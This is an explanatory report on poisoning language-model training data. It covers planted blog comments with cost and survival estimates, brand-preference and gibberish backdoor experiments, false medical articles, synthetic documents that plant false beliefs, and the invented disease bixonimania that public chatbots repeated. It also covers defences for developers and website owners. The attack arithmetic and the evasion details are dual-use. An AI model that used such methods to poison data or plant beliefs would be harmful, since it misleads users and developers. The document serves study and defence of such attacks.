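An attempt here means trying a page picked at random from the crawl, and most such pages have no comments. The number of comments the attacker would actually post is much smaller:

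250 ÷ (0.719 × 0.055) ≈ 6,300 comments

Graf and colleagues conclude that this is within reach of automated commenting. The arithmetic supports them, but it leaves out several obstacles.

In a separate count of 372,883 pages with comment systems, only 84,429, or 23%, accepted comments without an account. An attacker who used only pages of this kind would have to try more than 800,000 pages to find enough, but would still post about 6,300 comments.

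The 250 documents were also much longer than a 38-word comment, which is about 50 tokens. If their total of 420,000 tokens matters more than their number, the attacker would need 420,000 ÷ 50 = 8,400 comments in the final data, which would take more than six million attempts. The researchers also measured survival for fluent questions and answers, and random characters might survive less often.

The researchers also say that comments could affect more data than all of Wikipedia, but they compare Wikipedia's 0.067% share of the documents left after filtering with a 0.13% share of the pages before filtering. Reaching 0.13% would require a planted comment on every page that carries comments, or about 70 million comments in a monthly crawl of two billion pages. Each comment would also be only a small part of its page.

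### Moderators and spam filters

The estimate assumes that every comment appears on the page. To check that posting works, the researchers set up their own websites with WordPress, the software behind 85% of the comment pages in their count. They kept the default settings, which allowed anonymous comments, and all three of their automated posting methods succeeded.

The owner of a real website may restrict or moderate comments. WordPress' *Settings Discussion Screen* lists options to accept comments only from registered users, to approve each one by hand, and to close comments on an article after a set number of days. WordPress' *Comment moderation* explains that a comment that fails a site's tests stays in a queue until the owner approves it. A crawler would not find it before then. Some hosts turn on moderation by default. According to Edublogs' *Controlling Comments Using Discussion Settings*,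 new sites on that WordPress host hold comments from anyone who has not had a comment approved before.

Many owners also use a spam filter. Akismet's *99.99% Spam Detection Accuracy* reports that the company has blocked an average of 7.5 million pieces of spam an hour, so 6,300 comments would be about three seconds' worth. CleanTalk's *Web Spam Statistics Report 2026* (2026) reports that the company blocked 1.53 billion of 2.17 billion submissions, or 70%. Both companies count contact forms and registrations as well as comments, and neither gives the share of spam that gets through. A polite remark about cars is also unlike most spam, so these figures are a poor guide to how many planted comments would appear. If one in ten did, the attacker would have to submit about 63,000 comments instead of 6,300.

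### Why advertisements never reach the data

Anyone can also pay an advertising network to place text on thousands of websites. Graf and colleagues found that text planted this way could not enter training data.

A web page that shows ads usually contains an empty slot and a small program for each ad, not the ad. When a visitor's browser runs the program, advertisers bid for the slot and the winner's ad appears. Common Crawl saves pages without running these programs. The researchers found more than a million ad units on 330,567 saved pages. About 93% were empty placeholders, and none was a text ad.

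Some crawlers do run a page's scripts, as a browser would. The researchers loaded 10,000 of the pages this way, and most of the ad units filled. However, 76% of the units were frames from another website, whose contents browsers keep separate from the page's own text. Another 6% had text in the page itself, but none of it came from an advertiser. About two-thirds of this text was suggested topics from Google, and the rest was stray code.

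This result does not cover sponsored articles or ads that a site's owner places directly. Their text can be part of the page, so it could still enter training data. But the owner has to accept each one, which makes them hard to use on thousands of sites.

### Rewriting removes gibberish but keeps claims

Some developers have a language model rephrase web pages before training on them. To test how this affects planted text, the researchers planted versions of all four attacks from the 2024 experiment, each in more than 250 pages that had already passed the filters. They then cut the pages into paragraphs of up to 225 words and had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini paraphrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia.

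| Planted text | Pages | Pages where it survived |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger and random characters | 257 | 1.2% |
| Trigger and a repeated prompt | 310 | 1.0% |
| Trigger in a harmful exchange | 300 | 6.7% |
| Claim that one brand is better | 300 | 65.3% |

Paraphrasing changes a text's wording but keeps its meaning. Random characters have no meaning to keep, so they nearly always disappear. A claim that Citroen's cars are more comfortable than Renault's can be reworded and stay the same claim, and it may even look more trustworthy in the style of an encyclopedia. In the harmful exchanges, the answer survived in 70% of the pages, but the trigger, without which a model can't learn the backdoor, survived in only 6.7%.

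Rewriting therefore defends well against the gibberish attack but poorly against belief manipulation. Even against gibberish, it protects only partially if the developer also keeps original pages. In *RePro* (2025), for example, the final dataset combines the best original pages with the best rewritten ones, so the model still trains on much of the web in its original wording.

### Three pairs of brands

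Because fluent claims survived best, the researchers tested only belief manipulation on actual models. They reused three pairs from the 2024 experiment and favoured Citroen over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, and Pfizer over Moderna. For each pair, they wrote 60 questions with answers that favoured the attacker's side, then planted 40 and kept 20 for testing.

The imitation chats in the 2024 experiment were easy to spot, so the researchers compared three formats. One labelled the speakers "User" and "Assistant", one used only "Q" and "A", and one had no labels, so it read like an ordinary question followed by a reply.

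The researchers pretrained models with 65 million, 150 million, 260 million, 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters on web text from Dolma 3, using about 40 tokens per parameter. Each poisoned model's pretraining data included planted text about one brand pair, in one format and at one poisoning rate. The researchers then applied supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to the models, using the chat and safety parts of Dolci, the post-training data for Olmo 3. The fine-tuning data contained no planted text.

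They scored the models much as in the 2024 experiment, by comparing the probability of an answer with that of a copy in which the brand names were swapped. A score of 50% means no overall preference, and 100% means a complete preference for the attacker's brand. The table gives the difference in score, in percentage points, between models poisoned at a rate of 0.1% and clean models of the same size, averaged over the three brand pairs.

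| Model size | User/Assistant, before SFT | User/Assistant, after SFT | Q/A, after SFT | No labels, after SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 | 7.4 | 8.1 | 9.0 |
| 150 million | 20.1 | 5.6 | 4.6 | 7.7 |
| 260 million | 19.6 | 4.9 | 4.2 | 2.0 |
| 709 million | 20.7 | 0.9 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 | 2.6 | 2.2 | −0.3 |

Before SFT, the planted text had about the same effect at every model size, and the other two formats worked nearly as well as the imitation chats. SFT then removed most of the effect, especially in the larger models. The smallest model kept about 40% of the shift from the imitation chats, and the largest kept 14%. Unlabelled text, the format that looks most like a real comment, had no remaining effect at 1.3 billion parameters.

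The remaining 2.6 points may be partly due to chance. Each average covers only 60 test questions, 20 for each pair, and the clean models' scores after SFT ranged from 51.3% to 56.5%. The amount of planted text also made little difference after SFT. In the largest model, the shift was 2.3 points at a poisoning rate of 0.001% and 2.6 points at 0.1%.

Part of the drop could come from a change in the test. Before SFT, the researchers questioned each model in the format of its planted text. After SFT, they used the model's chat format, which no planted text had used, so the preference had to survive the training and also carry over to a new format. This change can't easily explain why larger models lost more, since models of all sizes faced it.

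### Share or number, before SFT

The results before SFT also give some evidence on whether a planted preference depends on the share of planted text or its amount. At a fixed rate of 0.001%, the shift grew from 3.0 points in the smallest model to 11.2 in the largest. If only the share mattered, it should have stayed about the same. Multiplying each model's training tokens by its poisoning rate gives the number of planted tokens, which matches the results better:

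| Planted tokens | Model size | Poisoning rate | Shift before SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26,000 | 65 million | 0.001% | 3.0 |
| 260,000 | 65 million | 0.01% | 9.5 |
| 284,000 | 709 million | 0.001% | 11.1 |
| 520,000 | 1.3 billion | 0.001% | 11.2 |
| 2.6 million | 65 million | 0.1% | 18.6 |
| 2.8 million | 709 million | 0.01% | 17.6 |
| 52 million | 1.3 billion | 0.1% | 19.0 |

About 270,000 planted tokens produced a shift of around 10 points in both a 65-million-parameter model and one 11 times as large, although they made up a far smaller share of the larger model's training data. Beyond about 2.6 million tokens, more planted text barely increased the shift.

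This resembles the pattern for gibberish triggers, which is a little surprising because ordinary text could contradict the planted belief. But the web probably contains few direct comparisons of Citroen and Renault, so the extra clean text may have done little to counteract the planted claims.

### The cost of 0.1%

The inclusion probability makes it possible to work out how many comments the largest model's 0.1% would require. The calculation starts from its training data:

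1.3 billion parameters × 40 = 52 billion tokens

0.1% of 52 billion = 52 million planted tokens

52 million ÷ 50 tokens per comment ≈ 1 million comments in the data

1 million ÷ 0.0013 ≈ 800 million attempts

About 27 million of those attempts would reach a page with comments. In total, the attacker would have to try a number of pages equal to more than a third of a monthly Common Crawl release.

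This assumes one 50-token comment per page, no moderation, and the same inclusion probability everywhere. It also assumes that every comment that passes the filters ends up in the 52 billion training tokens. That strongly favors the attacker, because those tokens are a small sample of a much larger pool and the attacker can't choose which pages a developer will sample. Reaching 0.1% of Olmo 3's full 8.14-trillion-token pool would take about 160 million surviving comments and 125 billion attempts, nearly 60 times the number of pages in a monthly crawl.

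A lower rate, 0.001%, is more realistic. To reach it in the largest model's data, an attacker would need about 10,000 surviving comments, or eight million attempts. The shift at that rate was still 11.2 points before SFT, but the attacker's main problem is that only 2.3 points remained afterward.

### Why the 2024 result was stronger

Zhang and colleagues also planted brand preferences at a rate of 0.1%, but theirs were still clearly measurable after SFT and DPO, in models of up to 7 billion parameters. The amount of planted text does not explain the difference. They used about 1 million planted tokens per pair (100 million divided among 100 pairs of brands and facts), whereas the 1.3-billion-parameter model in the 2026 study was trained on 52 million tokens about a single pair.

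Different post-training data may be a large part of the explanation. Zhang and colleagues used OpenAssistant and HH-RLHF, two older public datasets, while the 2026 study used parts of Dolci. *Value Drifts* (2025) tracked models' stances on contested topics, such as immigration, through post-training. SFT changed the stances early and strongly, and different SFT datasets pushed the same model in different directions. Later preference training, including DPO, changed little. If brand preferences behave similarly, the choice of SFT data would matter much more than the lack of a DPO stage in the 2026 study.

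However, Dolci does not erase everything a model learned in pretraining. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) pretrained models on different mixes of text about AI systems, then applied SFT on a Dolci mixture of 2.15 million conversations, followed by DPO. Models pretrained on positive accounts of AI still behaved better than the comparison models. A broad disposition may be more durable than a preference between two car makers, or the models may have had more varied text to learn it from.

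The variety of the planted text might also explain some of the gap between the two brand experiments. Zhang and colleagues planted 4,000 different exchanges in five chat formats. In the 2026 study, each model was trained on only 40 exchanges in one format, so at the highest dose each exchange appeared about 26,000 times. A model can memorise 40 short texts without forming much of a general preference. The models did favour the attacker's brand on new questions before SFT, so they had learned something general, but it may have been shallow.

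Nobody has tested these explanations by changing one thing at a time. Doing so would take little compute, since the largest model in the 2026 study trained in about nine hours on four servers. An obvious first test would be to repeat the study's SFT with the older datasets. The study also planted no factual errors, so it does not show how quickly false facts would fade.

### Defences for developers and website owners

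Graf and colleagues suggest that developers treat comments separately from the rest of a page, by removing them during text extraction or giving them their own filters. The necessary software largely exists. The *HTML2Text* documentation for Resiliparse, the extraction program used in the study, describes a setting for whether to treat comment sections as main content, and Trafilatura, another widely used extractor, has an option to leave comments out. Removing comments would also discard useful text, such as corrections to an article or readers' answers to each other's questions. Separate filters would keep more of this text but take more work.

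A developer could also use provenance (where a text came from) to give less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account. This would penalise many good articles for having an open comment form.

Comparing copies of a page from different crawls could reveal comments added after the article was published. A single new comment would not look suspicious, but a sudden wave of similar ones on old articles across many websites would. Many crawled pages, however, have no earlier copy to compare.

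Deduplication did not help in the study, but the researchers removed only duplicate documents, and two different articles with the same comment count as different documents. Olmo 3's pipeline also removes repeated passages, which might catch a comment pasted unchanged onto many sites, but probably not one that a language model reworded each time.

Website owners can require accounts, limit how quickly visitors can post, and use moderation tools that flag repetitive comments. WordPress runs most of the pages with comments, so stricter default settings in WordPress would protect many sites at once. Owners already have a reason to keep out spam, but they would be doing the work of protecting somebody else's model.

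Cleaning the training data doesn't stop attacks through text that a model retrieves from the web. In July 2026, Indicator described researchers who added as few as 13 words to a Reddit or Wikipedia page and got AI research agents to recommend products that don't exist.

### Languages with little text

The 0.13% estimate is for a pipeline that discards non-English pages, so it doesn't directly apply to models trained for other languages. Graf and colleagues warn that those models may be easier to poison, because less text exists in those languages and an attacker needs less to make up a large share of it. In a language with a billion tokens of web text, 20,000 surviving comments of 50 tokens each would make up 0.1%. Reaching the same share of Olmo 3's English pool would take about 8,000 times as many comments.

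One kind of publisher can already supply much of the text in such a language. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which collected 118 million articles from state media, found that such articles make up as much as 17.8% of the web data in Uyghur. A model trained on that data would learn much of its Uyghur from state media, although these articles are ordinary publishing rather than planted comments.

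Developers who publish their data and tools may also be more exposed, since an attacker can see which sources they use and test text against the same filters. In the 2026 study, using such tests to revise comments brought no significant gain, but the researchers leave open whether an attacker could make better use of the information.

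## False facts taught through documents: medical and general experiments

Graf and colleagues planted opinions about brands, and post-training removed most of the opinions' effect. They did not plant false facts. False facts could do more harm, for instance if a chatbot told a parent that a safe vaccine was dangerous.

### Vaccine misinformation for five dollars

In January 2025, Alber, Yang and colleagues at New York University published a study in *Nature Medicine* of models trained on altered copies of the Pile. They chose 60 medical topics, 20 each from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. According to TechSpot, the Pile contains more than 14 million references to these topics, in about 4.5% of its documents. Much of this text comes from edited sources such as PubMed, a database of medical papers. But Artsi, Sorin and colleagues (2025) report in *Challenges of Implementing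 LLMs in Clinical Practice* that about 27.4% of the medical concepts in the dataset come from unmoderated web sources.

The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to write 150,000 false articles in a day. They first replaced 0.5% or 1% of the text on the targeted topics with these articles. Models trained on the altered text produced more misinformation on those topics and more harmful content on other medical subjects.

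They then looked for the smallest dose that still had an effect. In a passage quoted by Tangermann in *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI’s Training Data Is Misinformation*, they report that 2,000 articles of vaccine misinformation, which cost $5 to generate, raised harmful content by 4.8%. The dose was:

0.001% × 100 billion training tokens = 1 million planted tokens

1 million ÷ 2,000 articles = 500 tokens per article

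Zhang and colleagues' gibberish trigger also clearly worked with a million poisoned tokens in a dataset of 100 billion. The effect on vaccine answers was much weaker. If a clean model gave harmful answers 10% of the time, a relative increase of 4.8% would raise that to about 10.5%, and an increase of 4.8 percentage points would raise it to 14.8%. TechSpot reports that over 7% of answers contained incorrect information at this poisoning rate, but that figure may be a different measure or refer to another of the models.

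The result is also close to the limit of what the experiment could detect. Carew, who summarised the study for other physicians, gives a P-value of 0.03836, which means that a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 4% of the time if the planted articles had no effect. The researchers tried several doses, which made a chance result like this more likely, and Carew points out that they used only one dataset.

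Some accounts make the attack sound more powerful than it was. Tangermann's headline continues with "the Whole Thing Becomes Compromised". NYU Langone, the hospital system where team member Eric Oermann works, says the researchers injected misinformation into GPT-4 and LLaMA 2, but the researchers altered only their own copies of the Pile.

The largest version of LLaMA 2 was trained on 2 trillion tokens, so poisoning 0.001% of its data would take 20 million tokens, or 40,000 articles, at an estimated cost of under $100. This estimate assumes that success depends on the share of planted text, which the experiment did not test. It also leaves out the cost of getting the articles through a developer's filters.

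### Why the medical benchmarks missed it

The poisoned models scored about as well as clean ones on five standard medical benchmarks. Such benchmarks cover all of medicine, mostly through exam questions with a fixed set of answers. If 2% of the questions concern vaccines and poisoning makes a model get an additional 5% of those wrong, its overall score falls by 0.1 percentage points. A model can also pick the right option in an exam and still write something harmful when a user asks an open question.

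The researchers measured harm in the text the models wrote. Artsi and colleagues describe the prompts as adversarial, meaning the researchers designed them to draw out bad answers. Patients asking ordinary questions might therefore see a smaller increase in harmful answers.

TechSpot reports that neither better prompts nor further training on instructions repaired the poisoned models. This differs from Graf and colleagues' result, but the two studies used different models, planted text and post-training data, so the difference doesn't show whether medical falsehoods are generally more durable than brand preferences.

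### Checking answers against a knowledge graph

As a defence, Alber and colleagues proposed checking a model's answers against a biomedical knowledge graph before anyone relies on them. The graph is a database of relationships, such as which drug treats which disease. Their program finds medical terms in an answer and compares the claims about them with these relationships.

NYU Langone reports that the program caught 91.9% of the harmful content from poisoned models, almost in real time and on consumer hardware. It checks the finished answer, so it works with any model. It could also catch a false claim that the model retrieved from a web page or made up.

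The program also raised false alarms. Recall is the share of harmful content that a test catches, and precision is the share of its alarms that are correct. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Artsi and colleagues report an F1 score of 85.7% and a precision of 81.3%. These figures are slightly inconsistent, because an F1 score of 85.7% with a recall of 91.9% requires a precision of about 80.3%. At either precision, nearly one in five alarms was false.

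The proportion of flags that are false alarms could be much higher in ordinary use, where harmful answers are rarer. If half the test material was harmful, a precision of 80.3% would mean that the program also flagged about 23% of the harmless material. At that rate, if only ten of a hospital chatbot's next 1,000 answers were harmful, the program would catch about nine of them and wrongly flag more than 220 others. A doctor who had to review them all might soon start ignoring the alarms.

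A knowledge graph can also be incomplete or out of date. TechSpot notes that even curated medical databases contain treatments that newer ones have replaced. Few other subjects have reference databases as detailed as medicine's, so the method would be hard to extend to history or politics.

### Teaching a finished chatbot one false fact

A rise in harmful answers doesn't measure how firmly a model holds any one false claim. The model might repeat the claim only when asked directly, or drop it as soon as the user objects. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested this by training finished chatbots on documents that presented a false claim as true. Safety researchers use this method, called synthetic document fine-tuning, to study how a model behaves when it is mistaken about its situation.

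The researchers began with a several-paragraph description of a world in which the false fact was true. A language model then planned and wrote news articles, textbook passages, academic papers and other documents set in that world, and revised each one. The documents averaged 500 tokens. For each fact, the researchers trained the chatbot on 40,000 of these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. Writing the documents cost about $80 per fact.

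40,000 documents × 500 tokens = 20 million tokens

This is 20 times as much text on a single claim as Alber and colleagues planted about vaccines in general. It also came at the end of training, with no later post-training to weaken it.

In most experiments, the researchers used Meta's Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, a chatbot with 70 billion parameters, and planted one of 24 false facts at a time. They compared the results with those of two simpler methods: stating the fact in the model's prompt and directly editing the weights associated with it.

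### Three tests of belief

Slocum and colleagues use "belief" to mean a claim that functions in a model the way its genuine knowledge does. They measure the depth of a belief in three ways.

The first is generality, or whether the model uses the claim in related tasks. One false fact was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. The researchers asked the model to write software for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Memorising a sentence about cakes would not by itself lead a model to use the higher temperature in these tasks.

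The researchers tested robustness by challenging the model. In one test, they told the model that it had been trained on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. In others, they asked it to find the errors in a text containing the false claim, or had a second model argue against the claim over four turns.

The third test used the model's activations, the long lists of numbers it produces as it processes a sentence. The researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier, to separate true from false statements using only these activations. They then gave the probe the planted claim and the fact it replaced. The claim passed if the probe classified it as true and the real fact as false.

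They also ran a stricter version of this test on a smaller model with 8 billion parameters. They planted 20 false facts and 20 true ones, added 20 facts they had not planted, and trained new probes to find any consistent difference between true and false. They tested each probe on a fact left out of its training.

None of these tests is conclusive. A probe might separate planted claims from real facts by their style, since the synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) warns that researchers can't assume a model believes a planted fact, and that the model may be playing a role in some contexts.

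### Which facts took hold

Training on documents worked better than either alternative. A model that had the false fact in its prompt often used it but tended to abandon it when challenged. Editing the weights directly rarely had a consistent effect. Models trained on documents usually kept the false belief, and some tried to persuade the second model that it was wrong. Success depended on how plausible the claim was:

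| Kind of false fact | Example | Resistance to challenge | Could the stricter probes detect it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ended | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Strong | No |
| Event before the training data ended | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Strong | In two of five cases |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Mostly strong | Usually |
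| Egregious error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often weak | Usually |

The results for recent events are less impressive than they look, because the unaltered model often treated the false claims as plausible already. The researchers chose surprising events, such as the fall of the Assad government in Syria, and planted claims that these events had not happened.

Models sometimes relied on an egregiously false fact in one setting but not in another. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. A user who asked only for a calculation would get a wrong answer, even though the model could recognise the error.

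When the researchers varied the number of documents, belief usually emerged between 2,000 and 10,000 documents (1 to 5 million tokens), though less plausible claims required more documents. This is several times the 420,000 tokens that Souly and colleagues needed for a gibberish backdoor.

Models learned the false claim better when the documents stated it directly and were consistent with each other. The reputation of the people and institutions cited made no clear difference, so models may learn almost as readily from an obscure source as from a respected one. Using many kinds of document barely affected answers to direct questions, but it made the models much more likely to apply the claim in other contexts.

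In a follow-up study, *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (November 2026) trained 25 copies of an 8-billion-parameter model, each on 10,000 documents about one false fact. The copies became worse at telling real things from invented ones as a side effect. As in the medical study, standard tests did not reveal the damage; scores on three general benchmarks hardly changed.

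### Documents labelled as false

Slocum and colleagues then put a disclaimer at the top of every document, stating that someone had written it to make language models believe something false. A longer version also listed the false parts. These disclaimers weakened belief in egregious claims but had little or no effect on more plausible ones.

The models could understand the disclaimers, and easily recognised the documents as false when the researchers asked whether they were trustworthy. But training rewards good predictions, and a model that has learned the false claim will predict the rest of the document better, even if the first line denies the claim.

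Replacing the training documents with example chats did prevent the false beliefs. Each chat included an instruction to pretend that the false information was true, and the trained model did not assert the claims when the instruction was absent. It had probably learned to give the false answers as part of a role.

In *Epistemic Goggles*, Penman (2026) tested models trained on documents labeled as fiction at both the beginning and the end. The models correctly identified the claims as fictional only about 9% of the time. Penman raised this to 91% by adding a component that alters how training changes the model's weights. A developer would still need to know which documents were fictional before using this component.

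The wording of a label may also affect whether a model believes a document. In a few small experiments, gabeorosan, a user of the forum LessWrong, found that a plain statement that a document was false had little effect. Attributing the document to a known fiction writer, or adding a credible expert's denial, weakened the model's belief significantly.

A short notice at the top of a satirical article on the open web may therefore not stop a model from learning the article's claims. A fact-checking article is less likely to teach the false claim, because it argues against the claim throughout and usually states the correct fact.

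### How much false text it takes to change an answer

In Slocum and colleagues' main experiments, every document about a fact supported the false version. An attacker on the web would have to compete with pages that give the true version. In *Layer of Truth* (2026, first released in October 2025), Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka varied the balance between true and false documents.

Researchers studied continued pretraining, in which a developer updates an existing model by training it on new text. They used 52 simple facts and four Qwen2.5 models from the Chinese company Alibaba, with 500 million to 7 billion parameters. For each fact, they chose a plausible wrong answer, such as naming the tiger instead of the cheetah as the fastest animal. They wrote the correct and incorrect versions of each fact in the style of encyclopedias, news reports, forum posts, social media and academic papers.

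| Share of the training text with the wrong answer | Replies giving the wrong answer |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% or 100% | More than 55%, up to about 64% |

Another 25% to 35% of replies typically matched neither answer, so when half the text was false, roughly 32% to 48% of replies must still have been correct. The paper's abstract states that poisoning of 50% to 100% changed more than 55% of responses, but that is true only of the two highest levels. The researchers tested nothing between 50% and 90%, so false replies became the majority somewhere in that range.

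Like Zhang and colleagues, they compared the probabilities the model gave to the two answers. During training, the model's preference often stayed the same for a long time and then flipped suddenly. When all the text was false, a visible shift appeared after about 1,000 training steps. The paper gives this as about 100,000 tokens, but at its stated 1,024 tokens per step, it would be about a million. A developer who tested the model just before such a flip might see no sign of a problem.

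This experiment exaggerates what planted text could do in a normal update, because the training data contained nothing except the 52 facts:

12,000 steps × 1,024 tokens ÷ 52 facts ≈ 236,000 tokens per fact

A poison share of 10% therefore means that the model trained only on text about these facts, and that 10% of this text was false. In a real update, the same pages would be scattered among billions of others.

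The training also sharply lowered the models' scores on a test of common sense, and after more than 1,000 steps their explanations of the false answers often turned into repetition or fragments. Training on similar text without falsehoods did much less damage, so the false content seems to be partly responsible. These declines are hard to reconcile with the abstract's statement that overall performance did not degrade.

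Churina and colleagues also found that concrete, common facts changed more than specialised ones. This is surprising because a well-known fact should have more support in a model's earlier training. It also fits poorly with Slocum and colleagues' finding that claims contradicting basic knowledge were the hardest to plant. The two studies used very different models and training text, so it is unclear which pattern would hold for web pages.

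### One repeated lie and many different mistakes

Models trained on the web often learn the right answer even when many pages give wrong ones, partly because mistakes tend to differ. Suppose 50 pages give the correct date of a battle and 50 give wrong dates, split evenly among ten dates. The correct date is then ten times as common as any wrong one. If an attacker writes all 50 false pages and uses the same date in each, the true and false dates are equally common.

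*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) examined whether anything beyond this counting favours the truth. Comparing the correct answer with one wrong answer would give a misleading result when there are many wrong answers. The study therefore adds up the probabilities of all of them:

share = P(correct) ÷ (P(correct) + total probability of the false answers)

If half the training text is correct, a model that only reproduces the frequencies in that text answers correctly 50% of the time, no matter how many different errors make up the other half.

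In models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, the share was about 5 points higher than frequency alone would predict when the model could not predict which error a text would contain, and about 7 points lower when the errors followed a pattern the model could learn. Random mistakes are hard to predict from the question, so training favours the correct answer, but a consistent set of falsehoods can be as easy to learn as the truth.

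This matters because organised misinformation usually repeats the same story. However, the effect in the study was modest, and the correct answer remained more probable than the selected false one. The researchers caution that their results are not evidence about commercial models.

### Larger models and longer reasoning

Slocum and colleagues found no sign that more capable models are more resistant to planted claims that conflict with everything else they have learned. They tested several model families with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, and the larger models believed the false facts at least as strongly as the smaller ones. They trained the most capable model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, on example chats instead of documents, and the false facts took hold especially well.

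Additional reasoning did not help either. The researchers had a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model write up to about 1,200 tokens of reasoning before answering and told it to look for contradictions, but its answers rarely changed. In one example, it mentioned that 350°F was common advice for cakes but still chose 450°F.

Longer pretraining may not reliably solve the problem. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) gave models examples of obviously true and obviously false claims, then tested them on common misconceptions and surprising truths, such as that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year. A model that judges claims by how plausible they sound will do badly on this test. Performance went up and down during pretraining instead of improving steadily.

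These experiments do not include the strongest models of late 2026. Slocum and colleagues suggest that current training gives models little reason to question their own beliefs, and that developers could change this.

### What an attacker on the web would still have to do

Of these studies, the medical one comes closest to an attack through the web, because the planted articles were a tiny part of a large pretraining dataset. It found a small effect. *Believe It or Not* produced much stronger beliefs, but this required thousands of documents about one claim. Those documents made up half the data in a final round of training that the researchers controlled.

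Documents planted on the web would be much more diluted, since five million tokens would be about 0.00006% of Olmo 3's web text. The model would also train on them before post-training instead of after it. These experiments don't show whether the documents would still produce a firm belief.

Slocum and colleagues' results for recent events suggest that a model easily accepts a plausible claim when nothing in its training contradicts it. But the next training dataset will contain true reports of a major event as well as the attacker's pages. An obscure product or a little-known disease may never get that much accurate coverage.

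An attacker needs none of this preparation to plant false text that a chatbot retrieves while answering. Such text may also be easier to correct. Sutradhar and Roger found that when an ordinary model went along with a false fact in its prompt, it almost always mentioned where the fact had come from. Models trained on documents containing the false fact presented it as their own knowledge and were less likely to abandon it when challenged. However, the prompts in the study clearly marked the fact, which a web page would not do.

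According to *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*, planted text that a deployed medical chatbot reads during use is often a more pressing threat than poisoned training data. The paper mainly discusses hidden instructions in a web page or clinical note, but false claims can enter the same way.

Users also can't count on a chatbot to point out that its sources disagree. *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) put contradictory statements into prompts of about 1,000 to 25,000 words and asked models for a person's name. In the shorter prompts, the models almost always gave one name without mentioning the other. They pointed out more contradictions when the prompt no longer asked for only the name, but still missed a large majority.

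## An invented disease and an invented brand: tests on public chatbots

In the experiments on false facts, researchers controlled what the models trained on. Testing a public chatbot is much simpler, because anyone can publish something false, wait, and ask the chatbot about it. But an outsider can't inspect the chatbot's training data, so it is easier to show that the chatbot repeats planted text than how the text reached it.

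### Bixonimania

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, noticed that few of her students knew how language models are built. She wanted an example they could trace from its first mention online to a chatbot's answer, as she explained in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*. So she invented bixonimania, a condition that supposedly gives people sore eyes and pink eyelids after too much blue light from screens. According to La Nación (2026), she chose the name because "mania" is a psychiatric term that no doctor would use for an eye condition.

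Her team began with blog posts in March 2024 and then uploaded two papers to Preprints.org, a server for research that has not been peer reviewed. *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (2024) appeared on 26 April and *Bixonimania* (2024) on 6 May. Both list their lead author as Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, a name that roughly means "lying loser", from a university that doesn't exist.

Anyone who read the papers would have realised they were fake. The first reports 92% accuracy in detecting the disease and adds that this is impressive "as this entire paper is made up". Its acknowledgements include a professor at the Starfleet Academy, for the use of a laboratory aboard the USS Enterprise. The participants in the second were "fifty made-up individuals", and the effect was strongest in people with skin types Q and Z, although the real scale has six types, numbered I to VI. Both papers define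 blue light as 500 to 700 nanometres, which is green to red.

However, the abstract of the first paper describes a rare disorder that affects "roughly 1 in 90,000 individuals", without any joke or admission that it is invented. Search systems often give a model only part of a page, so a chatbot may have received the abstract without the admission further down. Nobody outside the companies knows which passages the chatbots retrieved.

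### What the chatbots said

Chris Stokel-Walker reported the results in *Nature* in April 2026. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* repeats several of the chatbot answers he collected, all from April 2024. Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini attributed it to excessive blue light exposure. ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms matched the disease. Perplexity, a chatbot built around web search, gave its prevalence as one in 90,000.

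Some of these answers were to questions that named the disease, which chatbots can easily get wrong. Others were to questions a real patient might ask about discoloured eyelids and blue light. When Osmanovic Thunström described only the symptoms, the chatbots first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies. They suggested bixonimania only after she had ruled out the likelier causes and mentioned long hours at a screen.

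Medical language may have helped the hoax. *Multilayered Epistemic Disruption in AI-Driven Health Misinformation* summarises a 2026 study by Omar and colleagues, who sent 3.4 million prompts to 20 models. The models' safeguards did not reliably distinguish true claims from invented ones when both used familiar clinical wording.

In response to the *Nature* report, Google said that it had always been open about the limits of generative AI and that Gemini advises people to consult professionals on medical questions. OpenAI said that its chatbot had improved. La Nación describes answers from after the first wave that were more cautious but still wrong. Copilot said that bixonimania was "not yet" a widely recognised diagnosis, and Perplexity called it an emerging term. Several chatbots corrected themselves after the *Nature* report. A Wikipedia article now explains the hoax, so a chatbot that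 searches for the disease's name will easily find the truth. Its current answers are therefore a poor test of whether it would fall for a new hoax.

### A citation in a medical journal

In November 2024, the peer-reviewed journal *Cureus* published *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024), which described bixonimania as "an emerging form" of dark circles around the eyes and cited the second fake preprint. The researchers studied 250 real patients and found that those with more severe dark circles spent more time at screens, so a disease caused by screen light fitted their results well.

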